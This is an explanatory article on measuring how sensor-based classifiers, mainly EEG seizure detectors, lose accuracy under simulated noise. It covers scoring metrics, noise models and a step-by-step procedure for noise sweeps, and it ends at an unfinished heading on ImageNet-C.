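# How classifier performance degrades under sensor noise

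## Sensors, classifiers and the scores used to judge them

A classifier is a program that assigns its inputs to categories. Many classifiers take their inputs from sensors, such as electrodes on a scalp, seismometers in the ground, accelerometers on a machine, or cameras. Developers usually test these classifiers on recordings of decent quality. In use, sensors age, slip, lose contact and pick up interference, and the classifier has to work with the resulting data.

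In epilepsy monitoring, for example, a patient wears electrodes for hours while a program reads the electroencephalogram (EEG), the record of voltage fluctuations at the scalp, and raises an alarm when it detects a seizure. Most electrodes need a conductive gel, which dries out. *Flexible Multi-Layer Semi-Dry Electrode for Scalp EEG Measurements at Hairy Sites* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in impedance at the forehead from 5 to 15 kilohms over five hours, and adds that movement makes the contact unstable. Contact does not always get worse with time. In *Around the Clock*, a test of an electrode patch that people wore for nearly 24 hours, impedance at one electrode fell between the first afternoon and the next morning, though it could vary a lot during the night, partly with sleeping position.

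Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, simulated poor contact by adding slow noise, peaking at 200 microvolts, to a public set of EEG recordings. They then tested SeizureTransformer, the detector that had come first in a 2025 seizure-detection challenge. It found 57% of 340 seizures in the original recordings but only 6% after the noise was added. False alarms also fell, to 4% of their earlier rate, so ward staff would have noticed only a drop in alarms.

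### From the sensor to the decision

A detector like this turns voltage into an alarm in three stages, which Mohammadi and Zarei write as f = π ∘ h ∘ ρ. Read from right to left, the stages are preprocessing ρ, a neural network h and post-processing π. One of the detectors they tested, a version of the small network EEGNet with 1,649 adjustable parameters, is simple enough to follow through every stage.

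The seizure detector takes 18 channels as input, each the voltage difference between two electrodes. Preprocessing keeps the frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz, resamples the signal to 128 values per second, and rescales each channel by its own mean and standard deviation over the recording. It then cuts the recording into four-second windows that start one second apart. For each window, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the window is to contain a seizure. Post-processing averages the outputs for each second and marks that second as seizure if the average passes a threshold of 0.9. It then closes short gaps between the marked seconds and drops any stretch shorter than two seconds. Each remaining stretch is an alarm.

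The threshold turns a graded output into a yes or no. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, and with 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the model contains no information about that.

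### Training data, test data and frozen models

Developers divide their labelled recordings into three parts. They use the training data to adjust the numbers inside the network, called weights, and the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training and where to set the threshold. They use the test data only to compute the final score.

Related recordings have to stay together when a dataset is split into training, validation and test sets. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) built a benchmark from seismic recordings, machine vibration and distributed acoustic sensing, which uses an optical fibre as a long line of strain sensors. The fibre data consist of 994 short windows, with 694 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Each source file supplied one window with a small earthquake and one quiet window, and Kurosawa kept both in the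 same set. Otherwise, a model could have learned the background of a particular file in training and used it to score better in the test.

A frozen model keeps the same weights, preprocessing steps and threshold however bad the input gets. A noise test needs a frozen model, because otherwise a lower score could come from a change in the model instead of the noise. The threshold stays where the developers set it on clean data, and is usually called a fixed threshold. Frozen preprocessing steps can still use values calculated from the input. EEGNet's preprocessing, for example, divides each channel by the standard deviation of the incoming recording, and added noise makes that divisor larger.

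### Precision, recall and F1

Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) work through a real example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their model, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and they tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Their threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for every malignant tumour that surgeons treat. The same arithmetic applies to detecting seizures or earthquakes.

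| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Output at or above 10% | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Output below 10% | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Precision is the share of positive calls that are right: 414 / (414 + 164) = 0.72. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real positives that the model finds: 414 / (414 + 20) = 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

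F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two when they are far apart. On a set of children's recordings, EEGNet had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of these is about 0.4, but the F1 was 0.09, which is a fairer score for a detector that raised 74 false alarms a day.

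Van Calster and colleagues still advise against using F1 in medicine. The formula ignores the 296 true negatives, and the same table gives an F1 of 0.76 if "benign" is treated as the positive class. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one that met neither. The first is that a measure should, on average, give its best value to a model with the correct probabilities. The second is that it should either leave out the harms of errors or account for them properly.

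The objection that F1 ignores true negatives is weaker in continuous monitoring, where uneventful signal has no natural units to count. Mohammadi and Zarei score whole seizures, counting an alarm as a true positive if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it. Their main score is F1, and they also report false alarms per day.

### AUC

AUC uses no threshold. It is the probability that a model gives a higher output to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a model that ranks every positive above every negative, and 0.5 for a model that does no better than chance. In the ADNEX test, the AUC was 0.91, so the malignant tumour had the higher estimate in about 91% of the 199,640 possible pairings of the 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours.

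AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots recall against the share of negatives that the model wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative.

AUC depends only on the order of a model's outputs. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) points out that these outputs can shift a great deal from one dataset to another while the AUC stays the same, but that anyone who deploys the model has to choose a threshold beforehand. F1 depends on that threshold, so F1 and AUC can fall at different noise levels.

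### Gaussian noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

The simplest model of sensor noise is additive Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each value in the recording. The numbers follow a bell-shaped normal distribution centered on zero, and the standard deviation, σ, measures their spread. About 68% of them lie within one σ of zero and about 95% within two. If the numbers are independent of one another, the noise is white, meaning it has equal power at all frequencies.

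A σ of 10 microvolts may be harmless on one channel and ruinous on another, depending on how large the signal is. Testers therefore often state the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Power here means the average of the squared values. Each step of 10 dB is a factor of ten, so at 20 dB the noise has 1/100 of the signal's power, at 0 dB the two are equal, and below zero the noise is the stronger one. To reach a chosen SNR, Mohammadi and Zarei give the noise a variance (σ²) of r² × 10^(−SNR/10), where r is the root-mean-square amplitude of the channel. For a channel with an r of 50 microvolts, the formula gives these values:

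| SNR | Noise power relative to signal power | σ of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 5 µV |
| 10 dB | 0.1 | 16 µV |
| 5 dB | 0.32 | 28 µV |
| 0 dB | 1 | 50 µV |
| −5 dB | 3.2 | 89 µV |
| −10 dB | 10 | 158 µV |

The "signal" in this formula is the recording as it came from the sensor, which already contains some noise. A "clean" recording is one with no added noise. At an SNR of 0 dB, a poor recording therefore contains less of the brain's activity than a good one.

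Some studies measure noise in units other than decibels. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on authenticating quantum devices from their measurement curves, uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which σ = 1 matches the natural measurement fluctuation of each feature. A noise level on that scale has to be converted before it can be compared with one in decibels.

### Two kinds of random seed

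Computers produce random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Running the same program with the same seed produces the same numbers, which makes an experiment repeatable. A program may contain several random number generators. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, users should seed PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy separately.

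Noise tests involve randomness in both training and testing. A training seed fixes the random choices made while the model learns, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training examples. (*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a separate seed for each of these in its language-model experiments.) Changing the training seed produces a different model. A noise seed fixes the random numbers that the tester adds to the test recordings, so changing it tests the same model on a different sample of equally strong noise.

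Scores can vary with both the noise seed and the training seed, and averaging over one does not show the effect of the other. Kurosawa averages over three noise seeds and tests every model on the same noisy data, so no model gains an advantage from easier noise. The spread over those seeds does not show how a retrained model would have scored. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), on estimating the state of chaotic systems, does the opposite in one experiment. It varies the training seed over four values and keeps the test data and test seed fixed, so any difference in score comes from training.

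### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots a frozen model's score against the noise level. It starts at the clean score, the result with no added noise. Kurosawa's AUC values give four such curves. One is for CEPHALON, Kurosawa's own detector, which has deliberately duplicated internal parts, and the other three are for standard types of neural network.

| SNR | CEPHALON | Convolutional network | Temporal convolutional network | Transformer |
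|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 0 dB | 0.970 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| −2.5 dB | 0.939 | 0.572 | 0.532 | 0.805 |
| −5 dB | 0.899 | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.698 |
| −10 dB | 0.738 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The four models score within 0.01 of each other on clean data, partly because, as Kurosawa acknowledges, the clean task is easy. The small differences between them are a misleading guide to performance under noise, since the temporal convolutional network has the best clean score but is close to guessing at −2.5 dB, where the Transformer comes second despite having the worst clean score.

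Testing at a single noise level would not have settled the matter either. At 0 dB, the plain convolutional network scores 0.93 and the Transformer 0.89, so someone who tested only there would have picked the convolutional network, even though it falls 0.23 behind with 2.5 dB more noise. The question is what a tester can learn from the whole curve, including where the drop begins and how steep it is, that the clean score does not show.

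## Kinds of sensor noise and how they are simulated

A degradation curve describes how a model responds to one kind of noise, but the same model can respond very differently to another. When Mohammadi and Zarei added white noise to EEG recordings at an SNR of 2 dB, EEGNet's F1 fell by 0.43. A 60 Hz hum at nearly the same SNR (3 dB) lowered it by only 0.01, because EEGNet's 0.5–40 Hz filter removes most of the hum. Testers therefore have to choose which physical problem to imitate before choosing its strength.

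In the formulas below, x is the recorded value, y is the value after the simulated noise, and r is the root-mean-square (rms) amplitude of the channel.

### White noise and shot noise

White noise comes mainly from electronics. *Long-Term Polygraphic Monitoring through MEMS and Charge Transfer for Low-Power Wearable Applications* names resistors and amplifier chips as the main sources in a wearable recorder of body signals. White noise is modeled as y = x + σn, where n is a new random number drawn from a standard normal distribution for every sample. The noise makes a waveform look fuzzy and an image grainy.

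Properly working electronics produce very little white noise. The thermal noise of a resistor has an rms voltage of √(4kTRB), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, R the resistance and B the range of frequencies recorded. For 10 kilohms at room temperature and a 100 Hz range, this is about 0.13 microvolts. The 50 microvolts of white noise that gave 0 dB in the earlier example is nearly 400 times as large, so a test at that level must represent a stronger source of noise, such as a failing amplifier or strong muscle activity.

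Shot noise depends on the signal, and occurs in cameras because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √N. A bright pixel averaging 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, and a dark one averaging 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. The noise is therefore larger in bright areas in absolute terms, but it degrades dark areas more because it is a larger fraction of the signal. The model is y = Poisson(cx)/c, where x is the true brightness, y is the noisy brightness, and c is the number of photons per unit of brightness. A smaller c gives a noisier image. White noise cannot reproduce this pattern because its σ is the same everywhere.

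### Impulses, drift and mains hum

Impulses are brief, large errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, including impulse noise, which appears as scattered pixels of the wrong colour and can be caused by bit errors. In EEG, the usual causes are movement and "electrode pops". Mohammadi and Zarei simulate impulses with y = x ± 4r at up to 1% of samples, chosen at random. At 256 samples per second, 1% is two or three spikes per second on each channel. Real pops are more complicated because, according to *Improved Riemannian potato field* (2025), a brief loss of contact often produces a jump and then an oscillation as the equipment's filters respond to the jump.

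Drift is a slow change in the baseline, y = x + d(t), and bias is the special case in which d is constant. One cause of drift in EEG is the half-cell potential, a voltage that arises where a metal electrode meets the gel or sweat on the skin. *Analysis of a Low-Cost EEG Monitoring System and Dry Electrodes* notes that it can cause large voltage drifts, especially when the patient moves. Mohammadi and Zarei simulate drift in three ways: a sine wave with a period of five seconds, a random walk and a line with several bends. Studies use these names inconsistently. The "Drift" test in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant offset, which most engineers would call a bias.

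Mains hum comes from power lines and adds a regular ripple to the waveform. The noisy signal is y = x + αr sin(2πft + φ), where f is 50 or 60 Hz depending on the country. An EEG amplifier records the difference between two electrodes, so hum that reaches both equally cancels out. *Evaluating Major Electrode Types for Idle Biological Signal Measurements* explains that unequal contact impedances weaken this cancellation. In *Comparison between a wireless dry electrode EEG system*, which tests dry electrodes against a wired gel system, the dry electrodes' median power around 50 Hz was 2.6 µV² where impedance was below the median and 4.9 µV² where it was above.

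### Quantisation, clipping and lost channels

A digital converter rounds each voltage to the nearest of a fixed set of levels: y = Δ × round(x/Δ), where Δ is the distance between levels. When the steps are small compared with the signal, the error behaves like noise with a standard deviation of Δ/√12. Mohammadi and Zarei's 5-bit converter has 15 levels on each side of zero and sets its limit to the largest value in the channel. With a limit of 300 microvolts, the steps are 20 microvolts and the error has a standard deviation of about 6 microvolts. If one movement artefact reached 3,000 microvolts, the steps would grow to 200 microvolts, and every value within 100 microvolts of zero would be rounded to zero. Their 12-bit converter, with 2,047 levels on each side, did not change any detector's F1 in the first two decimals.

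Clipping happens when the signal goes beyond what the sensor or converter can represent. Every value above a limit L becomes L, and every value below −L becomes −L. This flattens the peaks of a waveform and turns the bright parts of a photograph plain white. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026), which tests activity and stress classifiers on wearable sensors, uses a severe version that sets the limit so that 40% of the samples exceed it, then raises the size of each value to the power 0.3. The second step compresses the differences that remain, so a value of 0.1 becomes 0.5 while 1 stays 1.

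A channel can also stop carrying data. Mohammadi and Zarei simulate this by setting every channel that uses a lost electrode to zero. Windmann and colleagues repeat the last valid reading, for up to the whole input window, on as many as half of the channels. These methods can affect a classifier differently, since a thermometer stuck at 21 °C gives a believable reading and one that suddenly shows zero may not. Lost or unusable channels are common in EEG. In *A 1000-hour EEG-EMG-audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (2026), the median number of bad channels per run was three with one recording system and five with another. With the first system, 13% of runs had ten or more.

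### Wrong labels, adversarial perturbations and new populations

Input noise changes the sensor values but not the correct label. For example, noise in an electrode does not change whether the patient is having a seizure.

Label noise corrupts the labels and leaves the sensor readings intact. *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) keeps each training label with probability 1 − η and otherwise replaces it with one of the other L − 1 classes, each with probability η/(L − 1), while leaving the test set unchanged. The experiment measures how well a method learns from partly wrong labels, which has little to do with how a trained model handles a bad sensor.

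An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that someone has calculated to mislead a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two formulas. Robustness to corruption is an average over the corruptions c that a classifier f may meet:

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here y is the correct class. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the worst change δ that is smaller than some budget b:

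min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

The worst case can be much worse than the average. Mohammadi and Zarei also tried the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers each input value, whichever pushes the output in the wrong direction, by the same small fraction of the channel's standard deviation. At a fraction of 5%, which gives an SNR of 26 dB on the detector's preprocessed input, SeizureTransformer's F1 fell by 0.56. White noise at 20 dB in the raw recording left the F1 unchanged, even though it has four times as much power relative to the signal. A good result in a noise test therefore doesn't show that a detector can withstand an attack.

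A change of population means different patients, machines or places, with no fault in the sensor. EventNet, another detector that Mohammadi and Zarei tested, had an F1 of 0.71 on recordings from Temple University Hospital and 0.46 on a set from Siena, with no noise added to either. In practice, population change and sensor noise overlap. An extra 0.5–40 Hz filter raised the Siena score to 0.61, so part of what looked like a difference between populations came from frequencies outside that band. Simulated noise avoids this overlap because the tester compares the same recordings with and without it.

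### A detached electrode

An electrode that has come off the scalp is harder to classify as noisy or faulty. The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of a system property from its acceptable condition, and a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input. By these definitions, the detachment is a fault, and the hum that the loose wire picks up is a disturbance. Other authors distinguish faults from noise by size. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015), which used vibration data from a bridge, counts Gaussian noise as a fault once it is much stronger than ordinary measurement noise.

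For a test, the more useful distinction is whether the channel still carries any signal. The recording can be written as y = as + n, where s is the brain signal, a is the share of it that reaches the amplifier, and n is noise. If an electrode has poor contact, a is still above zero, and a filter or a good classifier may recover some of the signal. If the electrode is detached, a is zero, and nothing can recover the signal from that channel. The two cases are indistinguishable only when n is so large that s has no noticeable effect on y.

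The size of an electrode's output alone does not show whether it is properly connected. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) notes that a bad electrode may produce either no signal or excessive noise. *A Machine Learning Framework for EEG-Based Prediction of Treatment Efficacy* (2026) describes badly connected channels that were 10 to 100 times larger than good ones and contained little or no neural information. Good channels can also be large, because electrodes near the eyes pick up blinks. Blinks made these working electrodes look bad in almost every participant in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which therefore checks correlation with other electrodes as well as variance, and rejects a channel whose highest correlation is below 0.4. The correlation check works because a disconnected electrode does not pick up the activity, including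 blinks, that neighbouring working electrodes largely share. It could still fail if two loose electrodes pick up the same hum.

Some hardware can measure electrode contact directly. The system in *A Novel OpenBCI Framework for EEG-Based Neurophysiological Experiments* sends a current of 6 nanoamperes through the electrode at 31.2 Hz and calculates the impedance from the resulting voltage. By Ohm's law, an impedance of 10 kilohms produces 60 microvolts.

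Simulating a detached electrode therefore means removing the signal, then either leaving the channel flat or filling it with noise. The contact noise that left SeizureTransformer with almost no detections models poor contact, because Mohammadi and Zarei added it to the complete EEG.

### Why one SNR figure does not fix the difficulty

SNR compares total power and ignores how that power is spread over frequencies. Suppose that an EEG channel has an rms amplitude of 50 microvolts, all of it between 0.5 and 40 Hz, and that a tester adds 50 microvolts of noise, for an SNR of 0 dB. At 256 samples per second, white noise spreads its power evenly from 0 to 128 Hz. A perfect 0.5–40 Hz filter keeps 39.5/128 of it, or 31%, and the rms falls by the square root of that share. Other kinds of noise fare differently:

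| Added noise, 50 µV rms | Left after the filter | SNR after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz hum | 0 µV | no added noise left |
| White noise | 28 µV | 5 dB |
| Noise between 20 and 40 Hz | 50 µV | 0 dB |

EventNet has no filter, and hum harms it nearly as much as white noise does. Hum at 3 dB, which barely affected EEGNet, lowered EventNet's F1 by 0.09, and white noise at 2 dB lowered it by 0.12.

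Noise can also vary over time. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* includes a test in which the SNR falls steadily from 30 dB at the start of a window to 5 dB at the end. The average noise power over the window corresponds to an SNR of about 13 dB. Constant noise at 13 dB would be stronger at the start and much weaker at the end, so which test is harder depends on where in the window the useful information lies.

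When a sensor has several channels, the effect of noise depends on whether it is independent or shared between them. For example, two neighbouring electrodes might each record 50 microvolts rms of EEG, with a correlation of 0.8. Many detectors use the difference between such a pair, which has an rms of 50 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 32 microvolts. If the tester adds 50 microvolts of independent noise to each electrode, the noise in the difference is 50 × √2 = 71 microvolts. The SNR is then 0 dB at each electrode, as the tester intended, but −7 dB in the difference that the detector uses. If the tester adds identical noise to both electrodes, it cancels and the detector receives a clean signal.

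Processing can turn independent noise into correlated noise. When a detector uses the differences A − B and B − C between three electrodes, the noise on B appears in both with opposite signs. If all three electrodes have independent noise of equal strength, the noise in the two differences has a correlation of −0.5. Another common step is to subtract the average of all electrodes from each one. *A 1000-hour EEG-EMG-audio dataset of Japanese speech production* warns that a single broken channel then contaminates all the others. With 19 electrodes, 1,000 microvolts of noise on one of them adds 53 microvolts of noise to each of the other 18, which is as large as the EEG in the example.

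Sometimes the shared cause is physical, as on a buoy cited by Windmann and colleagues, where a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. A simulation that draws separate noise for each channel does not cover such a case. A model can often compensate for one bad sensor by using the others, but this is harder when all of them are disturbed together.

### Uniform, Gaussian and Poisson noise in a satellite classifier

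Even the distribution of the random numbers can matter. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a program that checks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn the satellite. The program measures spin rate and friction, and summarises the changes in friction in two histograms. Two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of ten neurons, classify the histograms. One network checks for anomaly C and the other for anomaly D, each with three levels of urgency. On clean validation data, the program found every case of both anomalies.

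Longuet and colleagues used three kinds of random noise: Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, uniform between −1 and 1, and Poisson with mean 1. They scaled each to a chosen fraction of the signal's amplitude and added it to the measurements. For each time series and noise level, they made ten noisy copies, computed a histogram of each, and recorded the lowest and highest value in each bin. A program called Marabou then either proved that the network gives the original class to every histogram within those limits or found one that it classifies differently. In one example, Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude was enough for Marabou to find a histogram that changed the network's answer from the lowest urgency level of C to the middle one.

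At similar SNRs, the networks were much more robust to uniform noise than to the other two types, and least robust to Poisson noise. Under strong Poisson noise, the share of anomalies that the networks risked missing rose to as much as 100%. Longuet and colleagues tested random noise only down to an SNR of 35 dB, where the noise has about 1/3,200 of the signal's power, because robustness always failed below that. Removing up to half of the data points made little difference for most classes, but changing the amplitude by more than 2% often changed the urgency level.

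They do not explain why the three kinds of noise rank in this order, but the size of the largest values is a plausible reason. Uniform noise never exceeds about 1.7 times its rms. Gaussian noise exceeds 2.8 times its rms in about 0.5% of samples, and this Poisson noise does so in about 2%. Rare large values widen the limits around the ten histograms, which gives Marabou a larger region in which to find a counterexample. The Poisson noise also has a mean above zero, and this bias accounts for half of its power. It is not shot noise, because its strength does not depend on the measured value.

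These results are not comparable with an F1 from a noise sweep, because a single counterexample counts as a failure even if real noise would almost never produce that histogram. The proofs may also miss histograms that real noise could produce, since they use only ten copies. With 100 copies the limits were only about 2% wider, so the proofs probably miss little of the typical noise, but they could still miss rare extremes.

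### Measuring a sensor's own noise

The most direct way to choose realistic noise settings is to record with no signal present. An engineer can connect the inputs of an EEG amplifier to each other, or put the cap on a camera lens, and leave all other settings as they are in normal use. The standard deviation of the recording gives σ, and its spectrum shows whether the noise is white or has a peak at 50 or 60 Hz. *Long-Term Polygraphic Monitoring through MEMS and Charge Transfer for Low-Power Wearable Applications* does the same in a circuit simulation, switching off the signal source and calculating the noise for a contact impedance of zero (perfect contact) and of infinity (no contact).

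A photo taken with the lens capped has no shot noise because no light reaches the sensor. To measure shot noise, the engineer photographs an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels and plots the variance of the pixels against their mean. Shot noise gives a straight line with a slope of 1/c, where c is the number of photons per unit of brightness.

The ground under a seismometer is always moving, but two identical instruments placed side by side record nearly the same movement. Subtracting one recording from the other removes most of that movement and leaves the noise of both instruments. If the two noises are independent and equally strong, the standard deviation σ of each is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √2. Any noise that the instruments share, for example from a common power supply, also cancels, so this method does not measure it.

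The start of a recording can give a false estimate. In *A Machine Learning Framework for EEG-Based Prediction of Treatment Efficacy*, the signal in the first minute or more of every recording was 100 to 1,000 times larger than in the rest, because the software had not yet found a stable baseline.

The measured σ shows where a noise sweep can usefully begin. If a channel has an rms of 50 microvolts and the sensor's own noise is 2 microvolts, the "clean" recording already has an SNR of about 28 dB. Adding noise at 30 dB contributes only 1.6 microvolts, less than the sensor's own noise. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) sets the standard deviation of its simulated Gaussian noise to match the accelerometer's noise level.

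A short, quiet recording doesn't show how often electrodes pop or how far they drift over a day. Those simulation settings have to come from long recordings or maintenance records, which few published tests have. Mohammadi and Zarei acknowledge that they based their settings on knowledge of the field, not on measured artefacts. Windmann and colleagues chose the upper limits of their tests to make datasets comparable, and they recommend checking a model against a system's recorded faults before using it on that system.

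## How to run a noise sweep

A noise sweep scores a trained model on the same test recordings many times, with stronger noise each time. The program is little more than a loop, but careless choices can bend the curve or change which of two models comes out ahead. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Freeze the model, its preprocessing and its threshold, after choosing all three on clean data. Windmann and colleagues follow this rule when they select their forecasting models on clean validation data alone. If the tester resets the threshold at every noise level, the curve shows how the model would do with an operator who always knew how noisy the sensor was.
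2. Add the noise to the raw signal, before the model's own preprocessing. Noise added later skips the filters, so mains hum would make EEGNet look far worse than it is. The test would also miss any harm that the preprocessing itself causes, for example when noise inflates the number by which a detector divides its input.
3. Choose the units of the noise and a first grid of levels. The grid should start near the sensor's own noise and continue until the model is guessing. If it stops earlier, nobody can tell whether the score would have levelled off or collapsed.
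4. Draw several sets of random noise at each level. With a single set, a dip in the curve may be an accident of those particular numbers. Kurosawa reports the mean and standard deviation over the draws. Mohammadi and Zarei used one seed, 42, for every setting, so their curves come without such an estimate.
5. Give every model the same noisy recordings, so that none receives easier noise.
6. Score each run, and save the model's raw outputs as well as the score. The tester can then compute other measures later without running the model again.
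7. Subtract each model's clean score from its noisy scores on the same recordings. Raw scores mix the effect of the noise with differences between models and between patients.
8. Add levels where the score falls, and test every model at the new levels. A coarse grid can show that a model failed without showing how suddenly.

In pseudocode, with R as the number of noise draws:

```
for each model:
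    clean[model] = score(model, recordings)

for each level in the grid:
    for each seed from 1 to R:
        for each recording:
            z = standard normal numbers generated from (seed, recording)
            noisy recording = recording + sigma(level, channel) * z
        for each model:
            change[model, level, seed] =
                score(model, noisy recordings) - clean[model]
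```

The function `score` runs the complete frozen detector, from preprocessing to alarms. The random numbers z depend on the seed and the recording but not on the level, so raising the level scales up the same noise instead of drawing new noise. This makes the curve smoother, because neighbouring points differ only in noise strength, but an unlucky draw shifts the whole curve, which is another reason to use several seeds. *Timesynth* (2026), a framework for testing models of health signals, gives each level its own seed. Its points are therefore independent, but part of the difference between two levels comes from chance.

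The clean run needs only one pass because it contains no random noise. *ChronoFlow* (2026), a paper on generating irregular time series, uses three seeds at each corruption level and states that its zero level is one shared evaluation. Counting that evaluation three times would make the clean score look more certain than it is.

### From a target SNR to a standard deviation

One way to set the noise is to give each channel a σ of r × 10^(−SNR/20), where r is its rms amplitude. The alternative is to fix σ in physical units and let the SNR vary. The two methods treat a strong and a weak channel very differently:

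| | Channel with r = 60 µV | Channel with r = 15 µV |
|---|---|---|
| σ needed for 5 dB | 34 µV | 8.4 µV |
| SNR if σ is 20 µV on both | 9.5 dB | −2.5 dB |

Scaling the noise to each channel makes datasets easier to compare, which is why Mohammadi and Zarei do it for white noise. However, an amplifier's noise does not shrink when a patient's EEG is small. Relative scaling gives the weak channel only a quarter of the noise, so it hides that a noisy amplifier affects patients with weak signals most. A test of a particular device should set the noise level in microvolts.

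Relative scaling also depends on which stretch of signal the tester uses to compute r. Ten seconds of movement artefact at 1,000 µV in an hour of 50 µV EEG raise r from 50 to 73 µV, and the noise amplitude for a given SNR rises by the same factor. A nearly flat channel receives almost no noise.

Computing r separately for each short window causes a subtler problem. Suppose the EEG has an amplitude of 150 µV during seizures and 50 µV otherwise. At 0 dB, seizure windows would receive 150 µV of noise and the others 50 µV, so the noise level would indicate which windows contain seizures. A detector that only measured amplitude would score as well at every noise level as it does on clean data, because seizure windows would always have three times the amplitude of the others. With 150 µV of noise in every window, they would have only 1.3 times the amplitude. The tester can avoid the problem by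 computing r once per recording.

### Choosing the grid

One way to choose levels is to match each one to a recording situation. *Timesynth* uses 30 dB for a patient lying still at the bedside, 5 dB for a wearable sensor during exercise and 1 dB for a displaced electrode. These labels help readers judge the results, but their value depends on the evidence that, for example, a displaced electrode produces 1 dB.

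Even sensible levels can leave a gap in the wrong place. Mohammadi and Zarei tested white noise at five SNRs and found these changes in F1 from the clean run:

| SNR | EEGNet, Temple recordings (clean F1 0.57) | EventNet, Siena recordings (clean F1 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 dB | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 5 dB | −0.32 | −0.38 |
| 2 dB | −0.43 | −0.38 |
| 0 dB | −0.47 | −0.39 |

Almost all of EventNet's performance loss occurs between 20 and 5 dB, where there are no measurements. The drop could span 2 dB or all 15. The results at 5, 2 and 0 dB are nearly the same, and 50 dB adds only 0.16 µV of noise to a 50 µV channel. It would be better to use the same computing time to test at 12.5 dB, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the larger drop, and so on. If the drop is sudden, three extra levels are enough to locate it to within 2 dB. If both halves contain a similar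 loss, the decline is gradual and evenly spaced levels will describe it well.

Some kinds of damage have no natural unit such as the decibel, so the tester has to invent the levels. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of image classifiers, set the levels of its simulated sensor faults before testing any model, which prevents a tester from choosing, even unintentionally, levels that suit a favourite model. It compared clean and damaged versions of 500 images per dataset using two standard measures of image similarity, and required the similarity to fall with each level. The strongest level had to be harsh but still leave the classifiers above chance. Even then, the simulated sensor faults at level 5 were often harsher than more familiar corruptions at level 5, so level numbers are only comparable within one kind of damage.

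### Comparing with the clean run in pairs

A score from a few dozen patients is uncertain because another group of patients would give a different one. Mohammadi and Zarei estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 43 patients at random with replacement from the 43 in the Temple set, so some patients appeared several times and others not at all. They computed the clean F1 and every noisy F1 on that same selection, then took the difference between the clean score and each noisy one. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

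Testing the clean and noisy conditions on the same patients makes it much easier to distinguish a real loss from chance. SeizureTransformer had a clean F1 of 0.62, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.73. White noise at 0 dB lowered it to 0.52, well inside that interval, so a reader comparing the two scores might dismiss the loss as chance. The paired loss was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22, which excludes zero. Patients whose seizures are hard to detect lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of their effect.

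At 5 dB, the loss was 0.05, and the interval ran from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 0.13. Mohammadi and Zarei do not count this as a material loss because they require both a drop of at least 0.02 and an interval that excludes zero. The intervals measure only variation between patients. The sweep used one noise seed, so they do not measure how much the result would change with another noise draw.

### ImageNet-C and its error measures

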